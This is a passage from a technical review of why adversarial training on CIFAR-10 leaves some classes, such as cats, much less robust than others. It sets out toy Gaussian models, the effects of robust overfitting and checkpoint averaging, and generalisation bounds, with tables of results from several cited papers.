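Removing hard pictures and making them more varied can both improve robustness. A plausible explanation is that both stop the network from memorising particular hard pictures with their labels, a problem that grows late in training. FairAT also gives the network new views of the weak classes to learn from, which removal can't do.

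### Does difficulty add anything to class similarity?

A picture's difficulty depends partly on the other classes in the task, since the same cats were easier to classify among vehicles than among animals. Pictures can also be hard for reasons other than resemblance to another class. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) distinguishes three sources of difficulty: wrong labels, rare kinds of example, and complex examples that need more data or a more flexible model.

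Training statistics alone don't separate hard examples from mislabeled ones well. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) found that the distribution of forgetting events in CIFAR-100 was similar to that in CIFAR-10 with a random 20% of its labels changed. By this measure, a dataset of correctly labeled images can therefore look like one with many wrong labels.

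Deliberately changing labels gives clearer evidence. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, the researchers gave the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training pictures random labels, or removed them, and repeated PGD training:

| Hardest 5,000 pictures | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 86.8 | 46.1 |
| Random labels | 82.3 | 45.7 |
| Removed | 86.0 | 48.8 |

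Mislabelling is unlikely to be the main reason that these pictures are hard. Including them with their original labels raised clean accuracy slightly, while random labels lowered it by 4.5 points, so most of the original labels are probably right. For robust accuracy, though, the original labels were hardly better than random ones.

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) offers a possible explanation for the poor robust accuracy. Adversarial training keeps a picture's original label after perturbing it, even though the perturbation changes which labels fit it. For example, an ambiguous picture of a cat that has been perturbed towards "dog" is still labelled entirely as a cat. If this explanation is right, adversarial training itself creates label noise, and pictures that resemble another class would plausibly suffer most.

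Human judgements measure difficulty independently of any network. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, had three people label each CIFAR-10 training picture, and all three agreed on 60% of them. People most often confused automobiles with trucks, about 25–30% of the time, although these were the two most robust classes in Tian and colleagues' PGD-trained network. Difficulty for people therefore doesn't predict which classes are weak. However, some of this confusion may come from disagreement about what "automobile" and "truck" mean rather than from what the pictures show.

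The human results for animals are closer to the networks' results. People mostly mistook animals for other animals, and the majority label was "cat" or "deer" less often than it should have been, so some pictures of cats and deer seem to be ambiguous even to people. Both classes are among the weakest for robust networks.

Variety within a class is the best candidate for a source of difficulty other than similarity to other classes. In Vysogorets and colleagues' toy model, the boundary that minimises average error gives 12.1% error on the wide class and 4.8% on the narrow one. The distance between the two classes is the same for both, so the wide class has more hard points only because it is more varied. *GeoHard* (2024) measures class difficulty in text by adding a class's variance to its closeness to other classes. It calculates both from a sentence encoder's representations, without counting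 the classifier's mistakes, so a similar measure for images could avoid much of the circularity.

The evidence on whether variety within a class affects robust accuracy is mixed. Lee and colleagues found no apparent link between robust accuracy and feature variance. But *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that training with labels for subclasses within each class raised robust accuracy, which suggests that grouping varied pictures under one label makes robustness harder to learn. If variety also explains why some classes are weak, finer labels should raise robust accuracy more for cats than for automobiles.

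## Why does minimising average robust error favour the easier class?

If one class is more varied than another, minimising average robust error can mean making more errors on the varied class to make fewer on the compact one, even if training finds the best possible classifier. Xu and colleagues proved this for a problem with two bell-shaped classes, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

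### Two classes of unequal width

The problem replaces each picture with d numbers, called features. The two classes are equally common, and their centres lie at equal distances on either side of zero. They differ only in width, with one K times as wide as the other:

$$x \sim \begin{cases}\mathcal N(-\theta,\ \sigma^2 I) & \text{narrow class}\\[2pt] \mathcal N(+\theta,\ K^2\sigma^2 I) & \text{wide class}\end{cases}\qquad \theta=(\eta,\dots,\eta),\quad K>1$$

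The classifier is linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of the features and compares the sum with a threshold. All the features are equally informative, so the best weights are equal, which leaves only the threshold to choose.

With a single feature, the threshold is a point t on a line, and the classifier labels everything to its left as the narrow class. Let the centres be −2 and 2 and the standard deviations 1 and 2. The threshold with the lowest average clean error lies where the two bell curves cross. On the left of that point the narrow class is more common and on the right the wide class is, so moving the threshold either way would lose more points than it gains. Setting the heights of the curves equal gives

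$$4(t+2)^2-(t-2)^2 = 8\ln 2$$

and the relevant solution is t ≈ −0.34. The clean error is then 4.8% on the narrow class and 12.1% on the wide one. The wide class does worse even though the threshold is slightly on the narrow class's side of zero.

### How the attack moves the best threshold

Now let an attacker move any point by up to 1 unit. The most damaging move is towards the threshold, to the right for the narrow class and to the left for the wide class. A narrow-class point at x is still classified correctly only if x + 1 is below t. The robust error is therefore the same as the clean error in a second problem with centres at −1 and 1. In general, if ε is smaller than η, an attack of radius ε moves each centre from ±η to ±(η − ε) and leaves the widths unchanged.

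If the threshold stays at −0.34, the robust errors are 25.5% on the narrow class and 25.1% on the wide one. (They are this close only by coincidence. At a radius of 0.5, they would be 12.3% and 17.9%.) But −0.34 no longer minimises the average robust error. After the shift, the narrow class's curve has a height of 0.32 there and the wide class's has a height of 0.16, so a small move to the right saves two narrow-class points for every wide-class point it loses. Moving right keeps lowering the average error until the shifted curves cross, at t ≈ 0.24.

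| Widths | Objective | Threshold | Clean error, narrow / wide (%) | Robust error, narrow / wide (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Average clean error | −0.34 | 4.8 / 12.1 | 25.5 / 25.1 |
| 1 and 2 | Average robust error | 0.24 | 1.3 / 18.9 | 10.8 / 35.2 |
| 1 and 1 | Either | 0 | 2.3 / 2.3 | 15.9 / 15.9 |

Moving the threshold lowers the narrow class's robust error by about 15 points and raises the wide class's by 10. Average robust error falls from 25.3% to 23.0%, but a 24-point gap opens between the classes. The gap in clean error also widens, from 7 points to 18, although average clean error rises only from 8.5% to 10.1%.

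Xu and colleagues use this example to answer the objection that the gap is only a by-product of lower average accuracy. The attack changes which class the best boundary favours, and accuracy on clean data rises for the narrow class.

Their theorems give the result for any number of features. The classifier adds up the features and a constant b, and predicts the wide class if the total is positive. The best constant for clean error is

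$$g(\eta)=\frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,d\eta-K\sqrt{\frac{4d^2\eta^2}{(K^2-1)^2}+\frac{2\ln K}{K^2-1}\,d\sigma^2}$$

and the best constant for robust error is g(η − ε). The function g rises with η at a rate of at least d(K − 1)/(K + 1), so the attack always lowers the constant, which moves the boundary towards the wide class. Xu and colleagues also state that the robust constant stays positive. This isn't always true, since it is −0.24 in the example, but their conclusion needs only that it is lower than the standard one.

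### A perfect optimiser would produce the same gap

The last row of the table shows why the data matter. If both classes have a standard deviation of 1, the two curves are mirror images and cross at zero with or without the attack. The attack makes both classes harder to classify by the same amount, so no gap appears.

The objective matters too, because the same unequal classes have almost equal robust errors at the threshold that minimises clean error. A threshold of −1/3 would make the two robust errors exactly equal, at 25.2% each. Compared with the robust optimum, it would cut the wide class's robust error by 10 points but raise the average by 2.3 points, so minimising the average rules it out. In this model, the 24-point gap therefore requires both unequal data and an objective that minimises average robust error.

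The gap between the classes can arise even when optimisation succeeds. Both thresholds are exact minima, calculated from the full distributions of the two classes, so the gap can't come from a shortage of data, stopping too early or a poor local solution. A gap in a real network therefore isn't by itself a sign that the optimiser has failed, though it may have. The model doesn't show how much of CIFAR-10's gap comes from minimising average robust error.

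Training can also create a gap between two symmetrical classes if it treats them differently. Lee and colleagues showed this by giving one of two equally wide classes a larger training radius. In the equal-width example, a radius of 0.5 for the class centred at −2 and 1.5 for the class centred at 2 puts the attacked centres at −1.5 and 0.5. The best threshold moves to −0.5, halfway between them. Clean error is then 6.7% on the first class and 0.6% on the second, which had the larger radius. Ordinary PGD training and TRADES use the same radius for every class, so they create a gap only if the classes differ in the data.

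### When both classes lose clean accuracy

In the basic model, the narrow class makes fewer clean errors after the switch to robust error. This does not match the results on CIFAR-10, where PGD training raised clean error in every class. Xu and colleagues address the mismatch in a third theorem by adding many weak features whose centres lie at ±γ, with γ smaller than ε.

These weak features are non-robust because an attacker can move each one by more than the distance from its centre to zero. A standard classifier gains a lot by combining them, but the best robust classifier gives them no weight.

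Suppose we add 48 weak features with γ = 0.5 to the example, each as spread out as the original feature. The best standard classifier now has clean errors of 0.2% on the narrow class and 0.5% on the wide one. The best robust classifier doesn't use the new features, so its clean errors are still 1.3% and 18.9%. Using the robust classifier instead of the standard one therefore reduces clean accuracy by about 1 point on the narrow class and 18 points on the wide one.

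The standard classifier in this version is also nearly perfect on both classes, as standard networks are on CIFAR-10. A difference in width that hardly matters with plenty of information can matter a great deal when the attack makes most of it useless.

### Closer classes and larger attacks have the same effect

Lee and colleagues kept the unequal widths and varied the distance between the centres. They put the wide class at η and the narrow class at −αη on every feature, with α at least 1, so that a larger α means less similar classes. In their formulas, α and ε appear only in the combination

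$$h=\frac{(1+\alpha)\,\eta}{2}-\varepsilon$$

which is half the distance between the centres along each feature after the attack. Their first theorem shows that the wide class's error falls as α grows. Their second shows that the gap between the two classes falls too. Both hold for the best standard classifier on clean data, where ε is zero, and for the best robust classifier under attack.

For one feature and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the errors at the best threshold are:

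| Half-distance h | Error, narrow class (%) | Error, wide class (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 10.8 | 35.2 | 24.4 |

An attack of radius 1 moves the problem down one row, and so does placing each centre 1 unit nearer the other. Class similarity and perturbation radius are therefore interchangeable in this model, which would explain why changing either the neighbouring classes or the training changes the class gap.

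The same attack also widens the gap in error more when the classes start closer together. An attack of radius 1 raises the gap from 1.6 to 7.3 points when the centres are at −3 and 3, and from 7.3 to 24.4 points when they are at −2 and 2. Lee and colleagues prove this as a corollary, provided the classes remain far enough apart after the attack. The result matches their experiments with birds, in which adversarial training and testing widened the gap more when the other class was more similar to birds.

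If the widths are equal, the gap is zero at every distance, so in this two-class model similarity can only enlarge a gap that unequal widths have created. Class variance therefore matters more in the theory than in Lee and colleagues' measurements, where variance inside a trained network had no apparent link with class accuracy.

The idea that similar classes are harder to defend doesn't depend on bell curves or linear classifiers. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes earlier bounds in which robust error rises as two classes get closer. Closeness here is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution's mass would have to move to turn it into the other. Later work extends these bounds to many classes, but they concern total error and don't show which class has more of it.

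### Raising only the training radius

The examples so far used the same radius for training and testing. Ma and colleagues examine what happens when the training radius rises but the test attack stays fixed. The next table shows this for the example with centres at −2 and 2, standard deviations of 1 and 2, and a test radius of 1.

| Training radius | Threshold | Robust error, narrow (%) | Robust error, wide (%) | Average (%) |
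|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.34 | 25.5 | 25.1 | 25.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.08 | 17.9 | 29.4 | 23.7 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 10.8 | 35.2 | 23.0 |

Each step lowers the average robust error and widens the gap between the classes. The second step is especially bad for the wide class, which loses 5.7 points while the average improves by only 0.7. This resembles Ma and colleagues' experiments, in which stronger training made cats less robust and ships more robust.

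According to the paper's central theorem, the variance of robust accuracy across the two classes increases with the training radius whenever one class is wider. This isn't true without a further condition. If the test radius in the example is 1.5, the standard threshold has a robust error of 43.6% on the narrow class and 33.7% on the wide one. Raising the training radius to about 0.35 makes both errors 36.9%, so the variance falls to zero. The theorem holds in the example only beyond that radius, where the wide class has the higher robust error and the variance rises.

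Ma and colleagues also give formulas for classes of equal width, which seem to show a gap appearing without any difference in variance. The difference between the classes enters through a quantity K, separate from the width ratio above, which the theorem describes only as a positive constant. Solving for the best threshold with one feature shows what it is:

$$K=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the share of all examples that belong to the favoured class. When the classes are equally large, p is one half and K is zero, so the gap disappears. With equal widths, these formulas therefore describe the effect of unequal class sizes.

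### Equal widths and unequal class sizes

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) analysed this second case more fully in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*. Their two bell-shaped classes can have any centres and be stretched in any direction, but both have the same shape and width, and one is R times as common as the other. The paper compares only clean errors, under the best standard linear classifier and the best robust one.

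Demanding robustness has two effects. It changes the direction of the decision boundary, which usually raises clean error by the same amount on both classes if they are equally common. It also magnifies the influence of class size, which raises error on the smaller class and lowers it on the larger one.

Both effects are visible in a special case with m strong features centred at ±η and n weak ones centred at ±γ, all with a standard deviation of 1. The best robust classifier drops the weak features, and its clean errors are

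$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt m\,\eta\;\pm\;\frac{\ln R}{2\sqrt m\,(\eta-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

with a plus sign for the smaller class and a minus sign for the larger. The first term is the same for both. The second contains the whole difference between them, and it grows as ε approaches η.

Hu and colleagues give an example with 4 strong features, 48 weak ones, η = 1, γ = 0.5, ε = 0.75, and one class about 7.4 times as common as the other. The best standard classifier gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 points wrong in either class. The best robust classifier gets half of the smaller class wrong and almost none of the larger. If the classes were equally common, the best robust classifier would have a clean error of 2.3% on each.

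In this setting, as when the widths differ, the robust objective favours one class only if the classes differ in the data. Here they differ in size, but CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size. Hu and colleagues also write that a more complete theory should combine unequal sizes with unequal shapes.

Their experiments suggest that CIFAR-10's animal classes don't have equal widths. When they made the two classes equally common, adversarial training hardly changed the gap in clean accuracy on artificial bell-shaped data or on MNIST. It did change the gap between cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, which they attribute to cats being harder to learn.

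Hu and colleagues also criticise the proof of another of Ma and colleagues' theorems, which says that adversarial training produces a larger variance across classes than standard training when the widths are equal. They report a missing step between two equations and an inequality that is false at small radii. Even if they are right, the theorem's conclusion holds with one feature when K is positive. It follows from Ma and colleagues' class-by-class formulas, because a larger training radius increases the term containing K and leaves the other term unchanged. But K is positive only when the favoured class is the larger one, so the result doesn't apply to balanced data.

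### Distributions with heavy tails

The thin tails of bell curves also matter. Hu and colleagues repeated their analysis with Cauchy distributions, whose tails shrink so slowly that points very far from the centre are fairly common. When the classes were equally common, the best standard classifier and the best robust classifier under an ℓ∞ attack had the same clean accuracy.

With unequal class sizes, the results differed from those for bell curves. Let D be the largest difference between the two centres on any single feature. If the larger class is at least 2 + 4D² times as common as the smaller, the best standard and best robust classifiers both assign every point to the larger class, so the gap in error between the classes is 100 points for both classifiers. If the centres are far enough apart for the given imbalance and radius, robustness narrows the gap by raising error on the larger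 class and lowering it on the smaller.

They saw something like the first case when the classes were cats and dogs. When one class was 5 or 10 times as common as the other, the standard classifier already had almost no accuracy on the smaller class, so adversarial training could lower it only slightly. They suspect heavier tails are the reason, and they found that CIFAR-10's images are more scattered than MNIST's.

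These theorems concern differences in class size. The effect of unequal widths seems to depend less on the shape of the curves, at least in the one-feature example. With Cauchy curves with the same centres and width parameters of 1 and 2, the best threshold still moves towards the wide class, from −0.17 to 0.16. The robust gap grows from 5 points to 15, which is smaller than the 24-point gap for bell curves but in the same direction.

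### How much the model can explain about real networks

The theorems describe the best linear classifier, but a straight boundary is a serious restriction when the classes differ in width and there are many features. A more flexible classifier might avoid the gap completely. With 100 features and standard deviations of 1 and 2, a typical narrow-class point lies about 10 units from its class's centre, and a typical wide-class point lies at least 20 units from that same centre. A classifier with a spherical boundary could tell the classes apart by this distance. An attack of radius 0.2 on each feature can change the distance by at most 2 units, so the classifier would still get nearly every point in both classes right.

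Xu and colleagues also trained a small nonlinear network on simulated data with two features and saw a similar shift in the boundary. Distance from the centre separates the classes much less well with two features than with many, so this experiment doesn't settle what happens with thousands of pixels. Later research on nonlinear boundaries, reviewed in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), examines how the best robust boundary changes with the attack. It includes a proof that, under suitable conditions, this boundary approaches the best standard boundary as the attack radius shrinks to zero. Theory about class gaps has often kept to linear classifiers. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), for example, starts with a linear classifier, one hard class and one easy class, then extends the result to deep networks.

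With two classes there is only one boundary, so the wide class loses whatever the narrow class gains. In CIFAR-10, a class can share boundaries with up to nine others, and it can gain from one neighbour while losing to another. Hu and colleagues note that with more than two classes, the regions assigned to each class become many-sided shapes, for which error rates generally have no exact formula. The two-class model can show how a gap between classes arises, but it can't predict how all ten classes will rank.

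The theorems calculate the best thresholds from the true distributions, whereas a network sees only a training set and can memorise parts of it. They also minimise the share of errors directly, while real training minimises a loss such as cross-entropy. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) instead studies the robust error of the weakest class when the learner has only a finite sample. It builds on an earlier bound that depends on the number of training examples in the smallest class. This kind of theory can cover errors that arise because a network fits its training pictures better than new ones, which the two-curve model leaves out by design.

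The CIFAR-10 results also differ from the model in the ratio of errors between classes, and the model's simplicity alone can't easily explain the difference. In the example with weak features, the wide class has about twice the narrow class's clean error under the best standard classifier and 15 times under the best robust one. On CIFAR-10, PGD training left the ratio of cat errors to automobile errors almost unchanged, at about six. A general increase in difficulty fits that result better than a boundary shift that favours automobiles. The shift may still matter between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, or at larger radii, where cats lost robust accuracy while the average rose.

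## Does the course of training add to the gap?

The bell-curve theory describes the best possible classifier, but a real network's robustness also depends on how many epochs it is trained for. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, the choice of stopping epoch can change the weakest class's robust accuracy by several points, but that class stays roughly 25 to 30 points below the average.

### How class accuracies settle

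Benz and colleagues tracked the accuracy of each class through training. The class accuracies fluctuated early on and became steadier later, when the learning rate was smaller, but the gap between classes remained. On MNIST, the digit 9 stayed the weakest class through the later epochs. Stopping training too early therefore does not explain the gap.

Tian and colleagues tracked robust accuracy by class during adversarial training. On ImageNet, the gap between classes grew throughout a three-stage training schedule, reaching up to 80 points, and they attribute the growth to the schedule. But an untrained network has almost no robust accuracy on any class, so a gap opens as soon as it learns some classes faster than others. The growing gap is therefore better evidence that the network learned the easy classes than that longer training harmed the hard ones. The curves also cover only 12 randomly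 chosen classes out of 1,000.

### Swings from one epoch to the next

In *CFA*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) used PGD training on CIFAR-10 to train an 18-layer residual network for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. Between epochs 101 and 120, the weakest class's robust accuracy often changed by nearly 10 points from one epoch to the next, while overall robust accuracy changed by less than 1 point.

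At epoch 108, the network had its highest overall robust accuracy, 53.2%, but only 23.5% on its weakest class. Two epochs later, the figures were 52.6% and 28.1%. The class that had been weakest gained at least 4.6 points while the average fell by 0.6, so the other nine classes lost at least 10.6 points combined. Small shifts in the boundaries between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, could cause this.

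These swings make single checkpoints unreliable for comparing methods. The standard error of about 1.5 points for each class doesn't include them, because it reflects only the choice of test images, which are the same at every epoch. Researchers usually choose the checkpoint with the best average, which can come from an epoch that happens to be bad for the weakest class.

One remedy is to average the network's parameters over many epochs. After each epoch, the averaged parameters $\bar\theta$ move a little towards the current ones:

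$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\bar\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

Wei, Wang and colleagues set α to 0.85, so the average mostly reflects about the last seven epochs. They also tried a selective version, which skips any epoch where the weakest class has less than 20% robust accuracy on a small held-out set. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Average (%) | Weakest class (%) | Shortfall (points) |
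|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.7 | 20.1 | 26.6 |
| PGD, averaged parameters | 49.6 | 21.3 | 28.3 |
| PGD, selective averaging | 49.3 | 23.1 | 26.2 |
| TRADES | 48.3 | 21.7 | 26.6 |
| TRADES, averaged parameters | 49.7 | 24.2 | 25.5 |
| TRADES, selective averaging | 49.4 | 25.1 | 24.3 |

Selective averaging reduced the swings between adjacent epochs to less than 1 point and raised the weakest class's robustness by about 3 points. But average robustness rose too, so the gap between the weakest class and the average hardly changed with PGD training and shrank by only 2.3 points with TRADES. The swings therefore account for little of the gap, although they make it hard to measure.

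### Does robust overfitting hit weak classes harder?

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising until the end, while robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through and then falls, a pattern called robust overfitting. In the main example in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), robust test error rose from 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate cut to 51.4% at the end of training.

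In Wei, Wang and colleagues' PGD runs, clean accuracy rose from 82.3% at the best checkpoint to 84.1% at the last one, while robust accuracy fell. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined the test images that lose their robustness between these two checkpoints. The network still classifies the unperturbed images correctly, but they now lie too close to the decision boundary.

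If overfitting widened the class gap, the weakest class should have lost more robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last than classes did on average. The next table uses the same AutoAttack measurements.

| Training | Average, best → last (%) | Change (points) | Weakest class, best → last (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.7 → 43.0 | −3.7 | 20.1 → 15.5 | −4.6 |
| PGD, averaged parameters | 49.6 → 44.3 | −5.3 | 21.3 → 18.1 | −3.2 |
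| TRADES | 48.3 → 46.9 | −1.4 | 21.7 → 18.5 | −3.2 |
| TRADES, averaged parameters | 49.7 → 48.3 | −1.4 | 24.2 → 20.7 | −3.5 |

The weakest class loses about 2 points more than the average with TRADES. With PGD training it loses 0.9 points more, about the same as the standard error over five runs, and with averaged parameters it loses less than the average.

Whether the course of training adds to the gap depends on the measure, as it did for the switch from standard to adversarial training. With PGD training, the weakest class loses 23% of its robust accuracy and the average loses only 8%, but robust error rises by almost the same factor for the weakest class (1.06) and the average (1.07).

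Even the small differences in the table may overstate the effect. Wei, Wang and colleagues defined the best checkpoint as the one with the highest sum of average and weakest-class robust accuracy. Because the weakest class's accuracy varies so much between epochs, this rule tends to select an epoch where it was unusually high by chance, and some of the later fall is just a return to its usual level. Robust overfitting does lower the weakest class's accuracy, but it probably adds no more than a couple of points to a shortfall of about 27.

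### Features that classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose an explanation of robust overfitting that depends on relations between classes. Some of the features a network learns belong to one class, and others are common to several, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks. To measure how much a network relies on shared features, they calculate how much each internal feature contributes to a class's score on attacked pictures of that class. They then take the cosine similarity $C_{ij}$ between these lists of contributions for every two classes and add up the positive values:

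$$\mathrm{CAS}=\sum_{i\neq j}\max(C_{ij},0)$$

In their CIFAR-10 run, this total rose until epoch 108 of 200, when robust accuracy peaked, and then fell considerably by the end. Their explanation starts from the labels, which assign each picture entirely to one class. Wheels help the network tell an automobile from a cat, but they also raise the score for "truck", which adds to the loss. While the loss is large, learning about wheels still reduces it. Once the loss is small, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only automobiles have, such as the shape of the roof. It then has fewer other features to rely on when an attacker disturbs those.

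Experiments with knowledge distillation support this account. This method trains a network partly on another network's predicted probabilities, so an automobile can be labelled as slightly truck-like. Networks trained this way kept their shared features and overfitted much less.

The published comparison doesn't break robust accuracy down by class, so it doesn't show whether losing shared features most harms classes with many similar neighbours, such as cats, as one might expect. The leading example involves automobiles and trucks, which are usually among the most robust classes. The theory may well explain why robust accuracy falls late in training without explaining why it is lower for cats.

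### The best radius depends on when training stops

Raising the training radius can help or harm a weak class, depending on when in training its robustness is measured. Wei, Wang and colleagues trained eight networks at radii from 2/255 to 16/255 and attacked all of them at 8/255. At epochs 101–120, around peak robustness, the easy classes improved steadily with radius, but the weak ones, especially bird, cat and deer, became less robust once the radius passed 8/255. At epochs 181–200, a larger radius improved robust accuracy across the classes. The researchers conclude that a large radius helps weak classes mainly by reducing robust overfitting.

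This complicates Ma and colleagues' finding that cats lost robust accuracy as the training radius rose. They used a different attack, so the results aren't directly comparable, but whether a larger radius raises or lowers a class's robust accuracy could depend on when training stops. Wei, Guo and Wang report that overfitting gets worse as the radius rises from 2/255 to 8/255. This is compatible with the reduction in overfitting, which appears above 8/255.

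*CFA* also includes a toy model of why classes respond differently. Each example has one robust feature, which points to the correct class with a certain probability, and many weak features that an attacker can easily disturb. The robust feature is less reliable in the hard class. A larger training radius makes the best classifier rely more on the robust feature. Past a certain point, increasing the radius lowers clean accuracy more for the hard class than for the easy one, and raises robust accuracy less.

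Raising the robustness weight in TRADES from 1 to 8 produced the same pattern. The hard classes gained little robust accuracy and lost a lot of clean accuracy. But in the toy model the hard class's robust accuracy always rises, though slowly, so the model can't explain why birds, cats and deer became less robust around the peak.

Xu and colleagues proposed Fair Robust Learning, which enlarges the training radius for weak classes and gives their errors more weight. Wei, Wang and colleagues argue that the larger radius works mostly by limiting overfitting, but their figures only partly support this. At the best checkpoint, before most of the overfitting, the weakest class under Fair Robust Learning was already 3.7 points more robust than the weakest class under TRADES. By the last checkpoint, the difference was 4.6 points.

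### How much of the gap exists on the training pictures?

A class can be weak on test pictures because the network never learned to protect it, or because the network protects its training pictures but not new ones. Write $r$ for a class's robust accuracy on training pictures and $t$ for its robust accuracy on test pictures. Then

$$t_{\text{auto}}-t_{\text{cat}}=(r_{\text{auto}}-r_{\text{cat}})+\big[(r_{\text{cat}}-t_{\text{cat}})-(r_{\text{auto}}-t_{\text{auto}})\big]$$

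The part in round brackets is the gap on the training pictures. The part in square brackets is how much further accuracy falls for cats than for automobiles when the network classifies new pictures.

The split between the two parts depends heavily on how long training lasts. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) describes a wide residual network that, under attack, correctly classified every image in the CIFAR-10 training set but only 47% of those in the test set. Such a network has no class gap on the training set, so any gap on the test set must come entirely from generalisation.

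*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports a similar result for networks whose outputs can't change faster than their inputs, which makes it possible to certify their robustness. After 3,000 epochs, one such network had almost perfect certified robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set and did much worse on the test set. Networks can therefore find a boundary that protects nearly all the training cats, but they can't find one that also protects cats they haven't seen.

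Results are very different for a network whose training stopped near its peak. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, by Jin and colleagues, reports AutoAttack results for one such network, trained with PGD on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy on the test set was 47.4% on average and 12.9% on the weakest class. The average on the training set was only 7.5 points higher, at about 54.9%.

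These averages don't show how large the gap between classes was on the training pictures, but they make it very unlikely that there was no gap. If every class had a robust accuracy of 54.9% on those pictures, any class that scored higher on the test set would be more robust on new pictures than on the ones used in training. Six of the ten classes in Tian and colleagues' PGD-trained network scored above 54.9% on the test set, although the attack there was weaker. Without a gap in training, the weakest class would also have had to lose 42 points on new pictures, over half of the 75 points that the ten classes lost in total. If it lost only the average 7.5 points, it would already have been 34.5 points below the average on the training pictures.

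The gap between classes on the training pictures is probably large near the peak, and it shrinks towards zero if training continues until the network fits them all. The gap on test pictures changes much less. Late training seems to let the network memorise the weak classes' training pictures without learning to protect new ones. The 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 pictures are consistent with this, since a network could protect them only if it had trained on them.

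Generalisation can also change which class is least robust. Jin and colleagues measured a wide residual network's robust accuracy on each class and found that the weakest class on the training set was not the weakest on the test set. A training method that gives extra weight to the weakest class on the training set may therefore help the wrong class.

*Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models*, a Brown University student report by Ahn on CIFAR-100, gives the most extreme figure for a single class. A network trained at a radius of 1/255 had over 80% robust accuracy on the training pictures of foxes, a hard class, and 0% on the test pictures. But the test attack had a radius of 8/255, so if the training figure refers to the training radius, the attack was eight times larger on the test set. Accuracy on the training pictures also fluctuated for foxes, while it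 rose steadily for chairs, an easy class. Ahn concludes that the gap comes from differences in how easily classes are learned without an attack, and that robust overfitting makes it worse. Stronger evidence supports the first claim, but the CIFAR-10 figures suggest a smaller role for overfitting.

### A bound on the weakest class's error

Theory can give an upper bound on the weakest class's error on new pictures, given the network's mistakes on the training set. *WAT* (2023) analysed this problem using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. Jin and colleagues derived a different bound that also accounts for which classes the network confuses.

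Their bound uses the robust confusion matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the share of class j's pictures that the network assigns to class i under attack, and the diagonal is zero. Each column therefore adds up to one class's robust error, and the largest column total is the weakest class's error. The spectral norm of the matrix, written $\lVert C\rVert_2$, is the largest factor by which multiplying by the matrix can lengthen a vector. Three invented ten-class examples show what it responds to:

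| Errors under attack | Average error | Weakest class's error | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% in every class, spread evenly over the other nine | 44% | 44% | 0.44 |
| 80% in one class and 40% in the rest, spread evenly | 44% | 80% | 0.46 |
| 80% in each of two classes, all confused with each other; 35% in the other eight, spread evenly among themselves | 44% | 80% | 0.80 |

When errors are spread evenly, the spectral norm stays close to the average error, and one weak class barely changes it. The norm is much larger when a few classes, such as CIFAR-10's animals, are mostly confused with one another.

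With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the bound is

$$\text{weakest class's error}\;\le\;\nu\,\lVert \hat C_\gamma\rVert_2+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\nu^2K}{(m-8K)\,\gamma^2}\Big[\Phi+\ln\frac{nm}{\delta}\Big]}\right)$$

Here $\hat C_\gamma$ is the confusion matrix on the training set, where a picture also counts as an error if the correct class leads by less than a margin γ. K is the number of classes, m the number of training pictures in the smallest class, and n the number of layers. Φ grows with the perturbation radius and the size of the network's weights. The factor ν converts the spectral norm into the largest column total.

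The factor ν can be as large as √K, or about 3.2 for ten classes. Jin and colleagues tested a million random matrices and found that ν averaged 1.06 and never exceeded 1.16, so they consider the bound tight in this respect. But random matrices tend to have fairly even columns. In the second row of the table, ν must be about 1.75 because the error is concentrated in one class.

The second term of the bound shrinks as the smallest class gets more images, and it doesn't depend on which class is weakest. When all classes are the same size, it therefore gives no reason to expect a model to generalise worse on cats than on automobiles. The proof also assumes a plain feedforward network and an ℓ2 attack, whereas most of the CIFAR-10 experiments use residual networks and ℓ∞ attacks. The bound is better read as a reason to reduce concentrated confusion during training than as an estimate of any network's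 error.

Jin and colleagues added the spectral norm to TRADES as a penalty. The weakest class became much more robust, but robust accuracy on the training and test sets followed much the same course as with ordinary TRADES, including the late overfitting. The class gap can therefore narrow substantially while robust overfitting continues.

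## Can another training objective remove the gap on the same data?

Several training objectives narrow the gap in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, some with little drop in the average, but none described here removes it. The best result still leaves the weakest class about 14 points below the average, half the gap under PGD training.

These experiments keep the photographs and labels the same and change the objective that training minimises. If the gap narrows, the old objective was partly responsible for its size. A failure to narrow the gap is weaker evidence, because the new objective may be a poor one.

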